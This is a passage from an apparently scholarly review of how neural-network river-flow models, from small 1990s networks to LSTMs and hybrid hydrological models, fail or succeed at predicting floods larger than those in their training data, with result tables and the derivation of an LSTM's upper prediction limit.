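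Leaving much more room above the highest recorded flow allows a network to predict larger floods, but does not make those predictions reliable. A modeller on the Ahr could have let an output of 1 represent 1,300 m³/s. Every flow on record would then have been below 0.19, and any higher prediction would have relied on a part of the logistic curve that the modeller could not have checked against data. The modeller would also have needed to know in advance that 1,300 was the right number.

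Scaling away from the limits also kept training from slowing down, as Dawson and colleagues explain. Backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change, multiplies by the slope of the activation function. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 at an output of 0.5, but only 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, so the weights change very slowly near the limits.

Dawson and colleagues reported that networks could predict beyond their training range. They forecast the flow of the Yangtze at the site of the Three Gorges dam 48 hours ahead, using rainfall in four sub-basins and earlier flows at the site and upstream. Their network with logistic units missed the peak of the test flood by only 0.6%. But that peak, 50,300 m³/s, was just 2.2% above the highest flow in the training data, 49,200 m³/s. The scaling left enough room for that, provided the training flows spanned at least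 8,800 m³/s. The result shows that the precaution works for a flood slightly larger than any in the training data.

### Linear output units

The obvious remedy is to make the output unit linear, so that it returns a plain weighted sum and the scaling no longer sets a limit. By the middle of the 2000s this was common. It leaves the hidden units as they were, though, and if they are tanh or logistic units they still saturate. Take a network with two hidden tanh units whose output, in m³/s, is

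210 + 150 tanh(first sum) + 90 tanh(second sum)

It cannot exceed 450 m³/s either, but this ceiling comes from the trained weights rather than a modeller's choice. A modeller who wants to know the ceiling has to add up the weights.

Some modellers still scaled flows to leave room for new extremes after linear output units had made this unnecessary. In *Constraints of artificial neural networks for rainfall-runoff modelling*, de Vos and Rientjes (2005) scaled flows on the Belgian river Geer to between −0.8 and 0.7, leaving more room at the top because a new record high is more likely than a new record low. Their output unit was linear, so its output had no upper limit. They did not expect to need the room anyway, because their training data included the highest flows.

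A test on the river Pinios in Greece shows how networks with linear outputs behaved in practice. Lekkas, Onof and colleagues (2004), in *Application of Artificial Neural Networks for Flood Forecasting*, forecast the flow at one gauge seven hours ahead, using another gauge 55 km upstream. They trained on 26 days of moderate flows, used 23 days of low flows to decide when to stop training, and tested on 42 days that included flows above any in the earlier periods. The scores are Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies:

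| Network | Training period | Test period | Test period, with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, logistic units | 0.737 | 0.412 | 0.889 |
| Feedforward, ReLU units | 0.709 | 0.455 | 0.895 |
| Linear, adjusted continuously | 0.722 | 0.598 | 0.871 |
| Recurrent | 0.723 | 0.622 | 0.927 |

In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output, while a recurrent network also feeds the hidden units' previous outputs back in as a form of memory. All four kinds fitted the training period about equally well, so it was impossible to tell from the training scores which would predict higher flows well.

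Neither feedforward network could predict flows above a certain level. The logistic network was limited because it had one unit in each of its two hidden layers, so the whole forecast passed through a single bounded unit. The ReLU network's failure is more surprising, because ReLU has no upper limit. It may have failed because a ReLU unit can also produce a plateau if its signs are reversed. The expression c − a·ReLU(b − wx) rises with x until the unit reaches zero, then stays at c.

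The linear network did better than both, but the comparison is not quite fair because that network kept adjusting its weights during the test period, so it could learn from the high flows as they arrived. The error correction in the last column has a similar advantage. Lekkas and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the recent differences between forecast and measured flow, then added the expected error to the next forecast. The gain is far larger than any difference between the networks. The correction is very useful for a warning service with a working gauge, but it cannot help an engineer estimate how high the river would rise in a storm that has not happened yet.

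### Training on small floods and testing on large ones

Imrie, Durucan and Korre (2000) had already tested extrapolation experimentally in *River flow prediction using artificial neural networks*. They divided data from two British catchments, the Trent and the Dove, so that the validation period contained values above or below any in the calibration period, which an ordinary split-sample test does not guarantee.

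Imrie and colleagues compared two ways of training. In standard backpropagation, the modeller fixes the size of the network in advance and the computer adjusts all the weights together. Cascade-correlation starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time, training each new unit to follow the remaining error and then freezing its incoming weights. Imrie and colleagues added a guidance system to cascade-correlation to improve how well the network generalises. They also compared how well different output activation functions let the network predict beyond the calibration data. This second comparison addresses a separate fault, because better training can stop a network from fitting the quirks of one record but can't make it predict values above the maximum its output function allows.

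The most complete figures from this period come from the Neckar in south-west Germany. Shrestha, Theobald and Nestmann (2005), in *Simulation of flood flow in a river system using artificial neural networks*, concluded that a suitably configured network can forecast beyond its calibration range "to a certain extent". Shrestha's doctoral thesis, *River Flood Prediction Systems* (2005), on which this work was based, shows the extent.

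The thesis covers a reach of about 100 km, with hourly data from three floods. At the Rockenau gauge, the floods peaked at 1,930 m³/s in 1988, 2,225 m³/s in 1990 and 2,680 m³/s in 1993. Shrestha trained on the 1988 flood, used the 1990 flood to decide when to stop training, and tested on the 1993 flood, whose peak was 39% above the training peak. Using the 1990 flood this way favours networks that do well just beyond the training range, much like the held-back strip that helped Aguilar and colleagues choose the right curve.

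All the networks had linear outputs and inputs scaled to 0.2–0.8. Shrestha varied the activation function in the hidden layers, and besides the logistic function and tanh tried a mixture:

α tanh(u) + (1 − α)u

For inputs far from zero, this function keeps rising with a slope of 1 − α, so it never saturates. The last option was a purely linear function, which reduces the network to a linear regression.

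One gauge, Gundelsheim, had water levels but no continuous record of flow. Shrestha filled the gap with a hydrodynamic model, which calculates how water moves down a channel from the conservation of mass and momentum and the measured shape of the river bed. The simulated flows at Gundelsheim served as training data for a first network. Its output went into a second network for Rockenau, and the output of that into a third for Heidelberg. The table shows by how much the networks underestimated the 1993 peak, in m³/s, with and without this intermediate step:

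| Hidden activation function | Rockenau, directly from upstream gauges | Rockenau, by way of Gundelsheim | Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 343 | 184 | 153 |
| Tanh | 333 | 166 | 130 |
| Tanh plus linear | 324 | 147 | 49 |
| Linear | 246 | 128 | −61 (too high) |

The shortfall was larger for more tightly bounded activation functions, as expected if the units saturated, and the networks with logistic units did worst at every gauge. The one exception was a Rockenau network with tanh in both hidden layers, which fell only 100 m³/s short. Shrestha also chose the final networks with knowledge of the 1993 results, so that flood was not a completely independent test.

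On the record flood, the linear regression in the last row came closer to the peak than any logistic network, and at Rockenau it also beat the tanh and mixed versions shown here. Over the whole flood, the networks had similar average errors. Routing a flood from one gauge to the next is close to addition, so a method that extrapolates in a straight line has the right inductive bias for it.

Part of the shortfall at Rockenau may come from the data rather than the networks. An earlier analysis, which Shrestha cites, added up the flows that should have met there at the peak of the 1993 flood. The four upstream gauges gave 2,424 m³/s, 256 less than the Rockenau gauge recorded. A model that added its inputs perfectly would therefore have underestimated the measured peak by 256 m³/s, almost exactly as the linear network did. By this estimate, saturation explains perhaps 90 m³/s of the logistic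 network's 343 m³/s shortfall. The hydrodynamic model also underestimated the peak, because it has to conserve water and some of the water was missing from its inputs. Shrestha considers it an advantage that networks need not conserve water. It can be one for forecasting at a gauge, but it also allows a network to match a faulty measurement by predicting more water than was actually there.

No measurements existed for larger floods, so Shrestha multiplied all the upstream flows by 1.5 and used the hydrodynamic model's results as the reference. The networks' predictions were too low at all three gauges. The hydrodynamic model had itself underestimated the real floods of 1990 and 1993, so the true shortfall was probably larger. In the thesis, Shrestha advises using the networks only for floods up to the size of the 1993 flood.

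A similar test on the Rhine at Worms included a conventional method, Muskingum-Cunge, which uses simplified equations to pass a flood wave down a chain of short reaches. With the upstream flows multiplied by 1.5, the peak water level from Muskingum-Cunge was about 50 cm below the hydrodynamic model's. A network trained on data that included the highest flood available was 48 cm below, and a network trained only on smaller floods was 75 cm below. The larger training range therefore brought the network about as close to the hydrodynamic model as the conventional method was. The hydrodynamic model uses the full physical equations, but it may also be inaccurate in an extreme flood because, as Shrestha points out, its friction coefficients might change.

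The Worms experiments also show that an unbounded activation function is not always the better choice. When Shrestha trained on floods that reached 90.55 m and tested on a peak of 91.43 m, the mixed function's prediction was 4 cm too high and the logistic function's was 22 cm too low. On another flood, which peaked at 90.98 m, the mixed function's prediction was 72 cm too high and the logistic function's only 14 cm too high. The hydrodynamic model also overestimated that flood, so the data may again partly explain the errors. A bounded unit can look accurate simply because its tendency to predict too little cancels an error in the other direction.

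### Adding a flood to the record, or more networks

One response to networks failing above their training range is to extend that range. Hettiarachchi, Hall and Minns did this in 2005 by adding an estimated maximum flood (the largest the catchment could produce) to the training data. If the record reaches 400 m³/s and the estimate is 1,000 m³/s, the output ceiling rises from 450 to 1,125 m³/s with the usual scaling to 0.1–0.9. More importantly, a saturated network would fit the added flood badly, so training pushes the weights towards a response that keeps rising.

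A flood of 700 m³/s then lies between two training examples instead of beyond the last one. But nobody has measured a flow between 400 and 1,000 m³/s, so the network's response there depends on one estimated event and on how the network interpolates between that event and the rest of the data. The estimate has to come from outside the flow record, usually from another model. If it is 30% too high, the network will learn that error. The method in effect puts a hydrologist's judgement about extreme floods into the network, which is probably better than leaving it out.

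Hydrodynamic simulations could serve the same purpose. Shrestha had a model that could simulate floods 1.5 times as large as the real ones, but used those simulations only to test the networks, not to train them.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert (2005), in *A Bayesian method to improve the extrapolation ability of ANNs*, instead attributed poor extrapolation to standard training, which keeps only the best of many sets of weights that fit the calibration data about equally well. Their method bases each prediction on the whole range of plausible weights. An earlier paper, *Development of Stochastic Artificial Neural Networks*, had done this for synthetic data with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that samples possible weights in proportion to their plausibility. Kingston and colleagues report that the Bayesian network performed significantly better than a standard one on a real case that required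 extrapolation.

This should help when the best set of weights fits the data best only by chance. As with Pastore and Carnini's 100 ReLU networks, it cannot correct an error that all the plausible networks share, such as the plateau that bounded hidden units produce.

### The case against using networks at all

Some hydrologists doubted that the networks were worth the effort even inside their training range. Gaume and Gosset (2003), in *Over-parameterisation, a major obstacle to the use of artificial neural networks*, argued that a model with many parameters fits the noise and peculiarities of its calibration record and so generalises worse. They applied networks to two tasks, predicting river flow from upstream flows and predicting it from rainfall, and chose the size of the networks by performance on validation data, as hydrologists traditionally do with conceptual models.

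In both cases the procedure selected networks with two or three hidden units, and their validation results were very close to those of a linear model. For rainfall-runoff modelling, GR4J, a conceptual model with four parameters, appeared to do better than either. In 2007, Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about short-term forecasting.

Networks performed better elsewhere. On the Yangtze, Dawson and colleagues' logistic network had a typical error of 2,068 m³/s, compared with 2,998 m³/s for a linear regression. De Vos and Rientjes reviewed earlier work and found that in most studies, networks beat traditional statistical methods and roughly matched conceptual models.

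The high scores in this literature need careful interpretation, however, because most of the networks received the river's recent flow as an input. De Vos and Rientjes's one-hour-ahead forecasts for the Geer had an NSE of 0.96 but a persistence index of about 0.12. This index works like the NSE, except that zero is the score of a forecast that simply repeats the last measured flow. The network had mostly learned to repeat the latest flow, and its forecasts ran about an hour late. With rainfall as the only input, the NSE fell to 0.51. A linear model can repeat the latest flow just as well, which may be one reason why Gaume and Gosset found so little difference.

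Abrahart and See (2007) replied to both sets of critics in *Neural network modelling of non-linear hydrological relationships*. To show that a network can learn a nonlinear hydrological relationship when one exists, they took the relationship from the Xinanjiang model, a conceptual model in which the depth of soil storage varies across the catchment. The shallowest places fill first, and once a place is full, all further rain on it runs off.

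Runoff in the model rises nonlinearly with rain, so no linear model can reproduce this relationship. Suppose the catchment can store 100 mm of water and already holds 50 mm, and the parameter that describes how unevenly the storage is spread is 0.3. Then 25 mm of rain produces 4.8 mm of runoff and 50 mm produces 12.5 mm, so doubling the rain multiplies the runoff by 2.6. At about 76 mm of rain the whole catchment is full and every extra millimetre runs off, so 100 mm of rain produces 50 mm of runoff.

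Abrahart and See generated 5,000 random cases from the equation and used half for training and half for testing. They trained eight networks, some with one input missing. Four predicted runoff, and four predicted the share of rain that becomes runoff. They compared the networks with linear regressions on the same data and concluded that networks can capture nonlinear hydrological processes.

That answers the claim that networks are no better than linear models in principle, but it doesn't address the critics' practical point. Gaume and Gosset were worried about short, noisy river records, whereas the experiment used 2,500 error-free cases spread evenly over every condition. The experiment also did not test extrapolation, because rainfall ranged from 0 to 50 mm an hour in both the training and the test cases. Abrahart and See say that their findings hold only for the ranges they chose.

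### What hydrologists believed by about 2010

Hydrologists had little disagreement about extrapolation. De Vos and Rientjes wrote that data-driven models are valid only over the range of the records used to calibrate them, and Shrestha called this generally accepted. The practical advice was to include the largest known flood in the training data, leave room in the scaling for larger values, use a linear output unit, and switch to a physical model for much larger floods.

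The evidence behind this consensus came from very small networks and, in most cases, very few floods:

| Study | Hidden units | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues, Yangtze | 5 | about 200 six-hourly records from four floods |
| Gaume and Gosset | 2 or 3 | two case studies |
| Lekkas and colleagues, Pinios (feedforward) | 2 | 26 days, half-hourly |
| Shrestha, Neckar | 12 | 600 hourly records from one flood |
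| de Vos and Rientjes, Geer (daily) | 5 | about nine years |

The Yangtze network had six inputs and so about 41 weights. It was fitted to about 200 records, which were far from independent because the flow of a large river changes little in six hours. *Legitimising neural network river forecasting models* (Mount and colleagues, 2013) describes the typical network of this kind as a simple model that forecasts a short time ahead, mainly from recent flows at the same gauge or upstream.

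These studies had too little data to distinguish between two explanations for the missed peaks. One is saturation, which would affect a network of any size with bounded units. The other is that a network trained on one to four floods from a single river has hardly any examples of how a catchment behaves when it is very wet, and might do much better if it were also trained on other rivers that had flooded more severely. Hydrologists could test the second explanation only when deep learning let them train one network on hundreds of catchments.

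## LSTMs trained without the largest floods

In the early 2020s, many hydrologists still cited the small-network studies as evidence that data-driven models fail in extreme floods. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* that nobody had tested this belief on modern deep learning. They tested it by withholding the years with the largest floods from training and scoring the models on those years.

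Their main network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), now the standard deep-learning model of river flow. It reads a year of weather one day at a time, together with fixed properties of the catchment such as soil and slope, and carries its memory forward in a set of numbers called cell states. Each day it updates every cell state c and computes an output h from it:

c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g

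h = o × tanh(c)

Here g is the new information. The three gates, f, i and o, are logistic units, so they lie between 0 and 1. They respond to the day's weather and the previous day's outputs, and set, respectively, how much old memory stays, how much new information enters and how much of the cell's contents reaches the output. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the h values. A cell with f fixed at 0.8 keeps four fifths of its contents each day, like the bucket model, but it holds no water and nothing makes its gains and losses balance. Because tanh keeps every h between −1 and 1, the predicted flow has an upper limit, as in the older networks with bounded hidden units.

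### Training on ordinary years

Frame and colleagues used 498 US catchments with largely natural flow, none larger than 2,000 square kilometres. For each catchment, they fitted a standard flood distribution to the annual peaks and used it to assign each year the return period of its peak. They trained the models only on years with a peak at or below the 5-year level and tested them on the years between 1996 and 2014 with larger peaks. Because the LSTM takes 365 days of weather as input, they also dropped the year before each flood year to keep the training and test periods from overlapping.

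Frame and colleagues compared the LSTM with three other models: a variant of the LSTM that conserves water, the Sacramento model (a conceptual model) and the US National Water Model (a process-based one). They trained both networks on all the catchments together but calibrated the Sacramento model separately for each one. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, had already calibrated the National Water Model on data from 2009 to 2013, and the team could not repeat that calibration. Those years fall inside the test period and include large floods, which gives the National Water Model some advantage.

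The table also includes an ordinary test. The other three models trained on data from 1981–1995, and Frame and colleagues scored all four on every year from 1996 to 2014. High-flow bias is the percentage error in the highest 2% of flows. All figures are medians across catchments.

| Model | NSE, ordinary test | NSE, withheld flood years | High-flow bias, ordinary test | High-flow bias, withheld flood years |
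|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7.2% | −17.4% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13.1% | −24.1% |
| Sacramento | 0.63 | 0.66 | −15.6% | −31.1% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13.0% | −20.4% |

The LSTM had the best NSE and the smallest bias in the withheld years. NSE measures error relative to the variation in flow, which is much greater in a wet year, so the rise in every model's NSE in those years does not mean that floods are easier to predict. Bias is more informative here, and it worsened for all four models.

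The National Water Model gives a rough idea of how much of the damage came from withholding the floods. Its simulations were the same in both tests, so the extra 7 points of bias must come from the flood years being harder. The LSTM's bias grew by 10 points and the Sacramento model's by nearly 16. If harder years affect all models about equally, training without the large floods cost the LSTM about 3 points and the Sacramento model about 8. (The training years also differed in other ways between the two tests, so these figures are only approximate.)

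Frame and colleagues then looked at the highest daily flow of each year. For the withheld floods, the LSTM had the smallest average error except at return periods of 25–50 and 50–100 years, where the National Water Model was slightly better. They concluded that the old belief was wrong.

The LSTM probably did well partly because its training data included larger floods from other catchments. The 5-year threshold is different for each catchment, and an ordinary wet season on a rainy coast can bring more millimetres per day than a 100-year flood in a dry catchment. Many of the withheld floods were therefore larger than any in their own catchment's training data but within the network's overall training range. The Sacramento model was fitted to one catchment at a time. This explanation supports the idea that the networks of the 1990s missed peaks because they were trained on too few examples,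 though it does not rule out saturation.

Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observed Extremes*, took this advantage away by training a separate LSTM for each of 416 catchments in Central Europe. They withheld the years with floods above the 10-year level, about three per catchment, and compared the LSTM with three conceptual models. The table gives the median error in the flood peaks:

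| Model | Floods in training years | Withheld floods |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J | −41% | −54% |
| LSTM | −43% | −60% |
| HBV | −51% | −66% |
| SIMHYD | −53% | −69% |

The LSTM's predictions for the withheld floods mostly stayed below the highest flow in its training data, as saturation would cause. But two of the conceptual models, whose stores have no such limit, underestimated the floods even more. The choice of conceptual model made more difference than the choice between a conceptual model and an LSTM.

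### Why conserving water made the LSTM worse

*MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the mass-conserving LSTM that Frame and colleagues tested. Each of its cells stores an amount of water, measured in millimetres. Each day the network moves stored water between the cells and divides all of the day's rain among them. Each cell then releases a fraction of its water and keeps the rest. The predicted river flow is the sum of the releases from every cell except the "trash cell", which takes water that never reaches the gauge, such as evaporation.

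Suppose a fast cell holds 10 mm, a slow cell holds 40 mm and the trash cell is empty. Then 60 mm of rain falls, and the network puts 30 mm in the fast cell, 18 mm in the slow cell and 12 mm in the trash cell. If the fast cell releases half of its 40 mm and the slow cell releases a twentieth of its 58 mm, the river receives 22.9 mm. If the stored water and the rain were both ten times larger and the shares stayed the same, the river would receive 229 mm, because no tanh limits the output.

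The mass-conserving design extrapolates much better on a task where a quantity really is conserved. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add up 2 marked numbers in a list of 100, all between 0 and 0.5. Both kinds of LSTM learned this almost perfectly. On lists with numbers up to 5, the mean squared error was 0.8 for the mass-conserving network and 21.4 for the ordinary LSTM.

Frame and colleagues expected a similar benefit in floods, because an ordinary LSTM can lose the excess water of a record storm, whereas the mass-conserving one has to store or release it. They were surprised when the constraint increased the high-flow bias from −17% to −24%. They argue that a constraint can only remove functions that the network could otherwise represent, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better one. This argument works well for fitting the training data but is less convincing for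 extrapolation, where many functions fit the data equally well and a constraint that removes the wrong ones should help.

However, the assumption has to be right, and recorded rain often differs from the rain that fell. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates of average rainfall over a catchment are especially biased in extreme events. A mass-conserving network cannot make up for missing rain unless it has enough stored water, much as the hydrodynamic model on the Neckar could not make up for missing inflow. An ordinary LSTM, by contrast, can learn that a certain kind of catchment tends to produce more flow than its recorded rain would allow.

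A model can also balance its water budget while putting water in the wrong place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built a mass-conserving network that divides a snowy Colorado catchment into grid cells. One version uses precipitation as its only source of water, and the other can add or remove some to allow for errors and unmeasured flows. The network simulated the flow at the gauges accurately, but it released water from winter snow early instead of storing it until spring. They had trained it on river flow alone, so training did not directly penalise this error.

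Hoedt and colleagues had reported that their mass-conserving network was the best yet at predicting peak flows. Frame and colleagues' figures suggest that this depended on the years tested. In 1989–1999, the network's high-flow bias was slightly smaller than the LSTM's, at −16.8% against −18.0%, but in 1996–2014 it was nearly twice as large. Even so, the network had a much better NSE than the Sacramento model, which also keeps a water balance. Frame and colleagues infer that the fixed equations of the older models cause larger errors than faulty data do.

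### A network that sets the parameters of HBV

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hybrid model, which gives a network control over the parameters of a conceptual model. The design comes from earlier work by Feng and colleagues:

1. An LSTM reads the weather and the catchment's fixed properties and outputs 210 numbers.
2. Of these, 208 set the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, with 13 for each copy. Eleven of the 13 stay constant and two change from day to day.
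3. All 16 copies receive the same weather, and each passes the water through its own four stores.
4. The model averages the 16 outflows. It then spreads the result over the following days to allow for the time that water takes to reach the gauge, using the last two of the 210 numbers.
5. During training, backpropagation runs through the HBV equations to adjust the LSTM's weights.

This last step requires equations that the computer can differentiate, so hydrologists also call these hybrids differentiable models. The LSTM's outputs are still bounded, but they only control how water moves through stores that can hold any amount. As in Xu and colleagues' graph networks with a built-in minimum, the designer supplies the step that has to keep working outside the training range.

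The experiment covered 531 US catchments with 34 years of data each. The threshold was again the 5-year flood, which left 9,489 catchment-years for training and 3,429 for testing. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained five LSTMs from different random starting weights and used the median of their predictions. They also calibrated an ordinary HBV model for each catchment. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

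The gaps were much smaller for the flood peaks. The LSTM was slightly more accurate up to a return period of 25 years. Beyond that, it performed about as well as the hybrid, and for floods rarer than 100 years, HBV was similar. All three models had errors near 60% for these floods, so a model typically predicted only about 40% of the true peak. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also compared the hybrid and the LSTM in the three rarest classes, using different random starts. The hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons and the LSTM in three, with four ties, and the differences were smaller than those between random starts of the same model.

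The models failed for different reasons. The LSTM never predicted more than 78.9 mm a day, close to the limit of 83.9 mm a day that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calculated from its last layer. With that limit, it would underestimate a flood of 200 mm a day by at least 58%. Such floods are rare, but the limit mattered in the wet Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods with return periods over 100 years. Seven of the ten catchments with the largest errors there had floods above the limit.

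The hybrid and HBV did predict higher flows, but they still fell far short on the largest floods. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined four of these. In two, about as much rain fell as ran off, but HBV has no fast route from rain to river, so its stores spread the water over too many days. The hybrid can partly compensate by changing one of its daily parameters, but in heavy storms this parameter reached the limit of its permitted range. In the other two floods, both in Oregon, more water left the catchment than the rainfall data contained. Melting snow might explain the extra water, though HBV has a snow store and did not reproduce it.

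The hybrid's lack of a fast route for water is also a likely reason the LSTM did better in the dry central United States, where rain from short, intense storms can run straight off the surface.

Guan and colleagues combined the two kinds of model differently, by first calibrating a conceptual model and then giving its daily snow, soil and groundwater levels to an LSTM as extra inputs. For floods in the training years, this reduced the median underestimate from 43% to about 36%. For the withheld floods, the three hybrids of this kind underestimated by 55% or 56%, compared with 60% for the LSTM alone, and this improvement shrank quickly for floods more than twice the training maximum. The final prediction still came from an LSTM, so it had the LSTM's upper limit.

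### Why similar experiments led to different conclusions

In *Improving Physics-informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2024) reported that the hybrid predicted floods larger than any in training better than an LSTM did. They suggested that this was because the hybrid conserves water and makes flow depend on storage. The final version, *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (Song, Sawadekar and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 with Frame as a co-author. In it, their best hybrid outperformed the LSTM for floods with return periods of 5 years or more. For floods of 50 years or rarer, the hybrid's median NSE was 0.06 higher and its peak errors were lower in 80% of cases.

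These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two groups tested different hybrids, and the better one outperformed the LSTM by more. Song and colleagues found that their hybrid predicted extremes better when they let more of its parameters vary from day to day, a change that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had suggested after their own hybrid reached its limits. The choice of error measure for training also affected the hybrid more than the LSTM. Conservation of water can't fully explain the hybrid's success, because the mass-conserving LSTM also conserves water and did worse than the ordinary LSTM.

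There are also too few of the rarest floods to distinguish between models that perform similarly. In Frame and colleagues' test period, only 84 catchment-years had a peak above the 100-year level, and 91 had one between the 50-year and 100-year levels. Neighbouring catchments often flood in the same storm, so there were even fewer independent events. Small differences in how return periods are calculated can also move a flood from one class to another. Frame and colleagues used the highest instantaneous flow of each year, while Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used daily averages.

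Median scores over whole years are a poor measure of how well a model predicts these floods. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) added a fast route to an hourly hybrid model for rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it. Peak errors fell in every return-period class, but the median NSE rose only from 0.706 to 0.710.

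Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the hybrid with an hourly LSTM. The LSTM had a slightly higher median NSE (0.726 against 0.710), but its peak error for floods with return periods above 100 years was 59.4%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. This is weaker evidence for the hybrid than it appears, because the two models used different rainfall data and rainfall errors matter most in extreme storms. Yang and colleagues also split their data by date instead of withholding floods by size.

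Yang and colleagues cite Frame and colleagues among the studies showing that LSTMs may predict unseen extremes poorly. The LSTM's high-flow bias did more than double in the withheld years, but it was the smallest of the four models' biases and grew the least among the three models trained without the floods. The study therefore does not support the wider claim that LSTMs degrade more than physically based models. Guan and colleagues cite the same paper as relying on general scores unsuited to floods of unseen size, although Frame and colleagues did measure peak errors by return period.

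A flood service would train its model on every large flood in its records. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues stress that withholding the largest floods, as these experiments do, makes the LSTM's limit lower than it would be in practice. But training on the full record doesn't remove the limit, and an engineer designing a dam for a 1,000-year flood still needs a prediction above it.

### The Mississippi flood of 2011

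Routine validation can also remove important data from a network's training set. This may have happened in *Accelerating HEC-RAS*, in which Holmberg, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate HEC-RAS, the hydraulic model of the US Army Corps of Engineers, on 67 stretches of river in the Mississippi basin. Each network includes a neural operator, which learns to turn one whole curve into another. Here the curves are profiles of the river along its length. The network uses the past 12 hours to predict the water level and flow at every cross-section one hour ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next hour, and repeats this for a year.

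The training data came from HEC-RAS simulations of 2002, which had a moderate flood, and 2008, which had a 50-year flood. The test year was 2011, when the Mississippi had a historic flood. Across all 67 stretches, the median error in water level was 9 cm and the mean was 55 cm. On the stretch below Vicksburg, one version of the network badly underestimated the flood peak and began to oscillate, while another with more training data followed the flood well.

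The paper describes the extra training data in two incompatible ways. In one account, the failed network had trained on 80% of the 2002 and 2008 data, with the rest held back for validation, and the successful one had trained on all of it. In the other, Holmberg and colleagues added data from the first quarter of 2011, including the rise of the flood itself. The success would be a real case of extrapolation under the first account, but under the second the network had already trained on part of the flood it was supposed to predict.

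Both accounts clearly show that the first network failed, even though the test was easier than a real forecast. The network received the correct upstream flow and downstream water level every hour, and it only had to match another HEC-RAS simulation.

### Process-based models catch up

The strongest reason to accept an LSTM's upper limit has been its accuracy on everything else. That advantage has now almost gone. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, developed a process-based model called CaRT+ that has 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network in its daily calculations. Xia started from a simpler model and, with help from AI agents, looked for systematic errors, took a possible physical cause from the literature and kept the change if it improved the results. The table shows median NSE in years held out from training:

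| Region | Catchments | CaRT+ | Two kinds of LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 602 | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| United States | 593 | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| Australia | 505 | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

The Australian result is the most persuasive, because Xia had not used any Australian catchments while developing the model. An ensemble of three LSTMs still slightly outperformed an ensemble of CaRT+ models, by 0.003 to 0.012.

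Xia also questions how much the network contributes to a hybrid with 16 copies of HBV. In earlier studies that Xia cites, one copy with constant parameters had an NSE of 0.63 and the average of 16 copies had an NSE of 0.71. Letting a network change the parameters every day added only 0.018. Much of the hybrid's accuracy over ordinary years therefore seems to come from averaging, though Song and colleagues' results suggest that the daily changes matter more in extreme floods. Xia divided the data by date, as Yang and colleagues did, so CaRT+'s high scores do not measure how well it would predict floods larger than any in its calibration data.

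## An LSTM given storms larger than those it was trained on

Baste and colleagues trained an LSTM on data from Swiss rivers, floods included, then replaced the rain on some wet days with storms of the size that engineers plan for. The predicted flow never rose above 60 mm a day, about a third of the largest flow in the training data. The LSTM's full equations show how that can happen.

### The equations

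Each day the network receives a list of inputs, x. It also carries over two lists from the day before, the cell states c′ and the outputs h′, with one number in each list for every cell. From these it computes six quantities per cell:

| Quantity | Formula | Range | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | i = σ(W₁x + U₁h′ + b₁) | 0 to 1 | Sets how much new information enters the cell |
| Forget gate | f = σ(W₂x + U₂h′ + b₂) | 0 to 1 | Sets how much of the old contents stays |
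| New information | g = tanh(W₃x + U₃h′ + b₃) | −1 to 1 | Supplies what may enter |
| Output gate | o = σ(W₄x + U₄h′ + b₄) | 0 to 1 | Sets how much of the contents reaches the output |
| Cell state | c = f × c′ + i × g | No fixed limit | Stores the memory |
| Output | h = o × tanh(c) | −1 to 1 | Goes to the last layer and to the next day's gates |

Here σ is the logistic function, each W and U is a table of weights, and each b is a list of constants. A forget gate value of 1 means that the cell forgets nothing. Baste and colleagues started the forget gate's constants at 3. Since σ(3) is 0.95, an untrained cell with no other signal keeps 95% of its contents each day and loses half in about two weeks.

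The last layer then takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all n cells:

y = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + wₙhₙ

### The highest flow a trained LSTM can predict

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, used these equations to derive a theoretical prediction limit. Every h lies between −1 and 1, so the term w₁h₁ is largest when h₁ is close to 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of w₁, and even then it stays below the absolute value |w₁|. The same holds for every other cell, which gives

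y < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|

Training fixes everything on the right-hand side, so no weather can push the prediction past it.

A network with three cells, output weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a constant of 0.1 has an upper limit of 0.1 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.6. This limit is usually in standardised units, because modellers usually subtract the mean from the flows and divide by the standard deviation before training. If the flow has a mean of 1.5 mm a day and a standard deviation of 3 mm a day, the limit is 1.5 + 3 × 3.6 = 12.3 mm a day.

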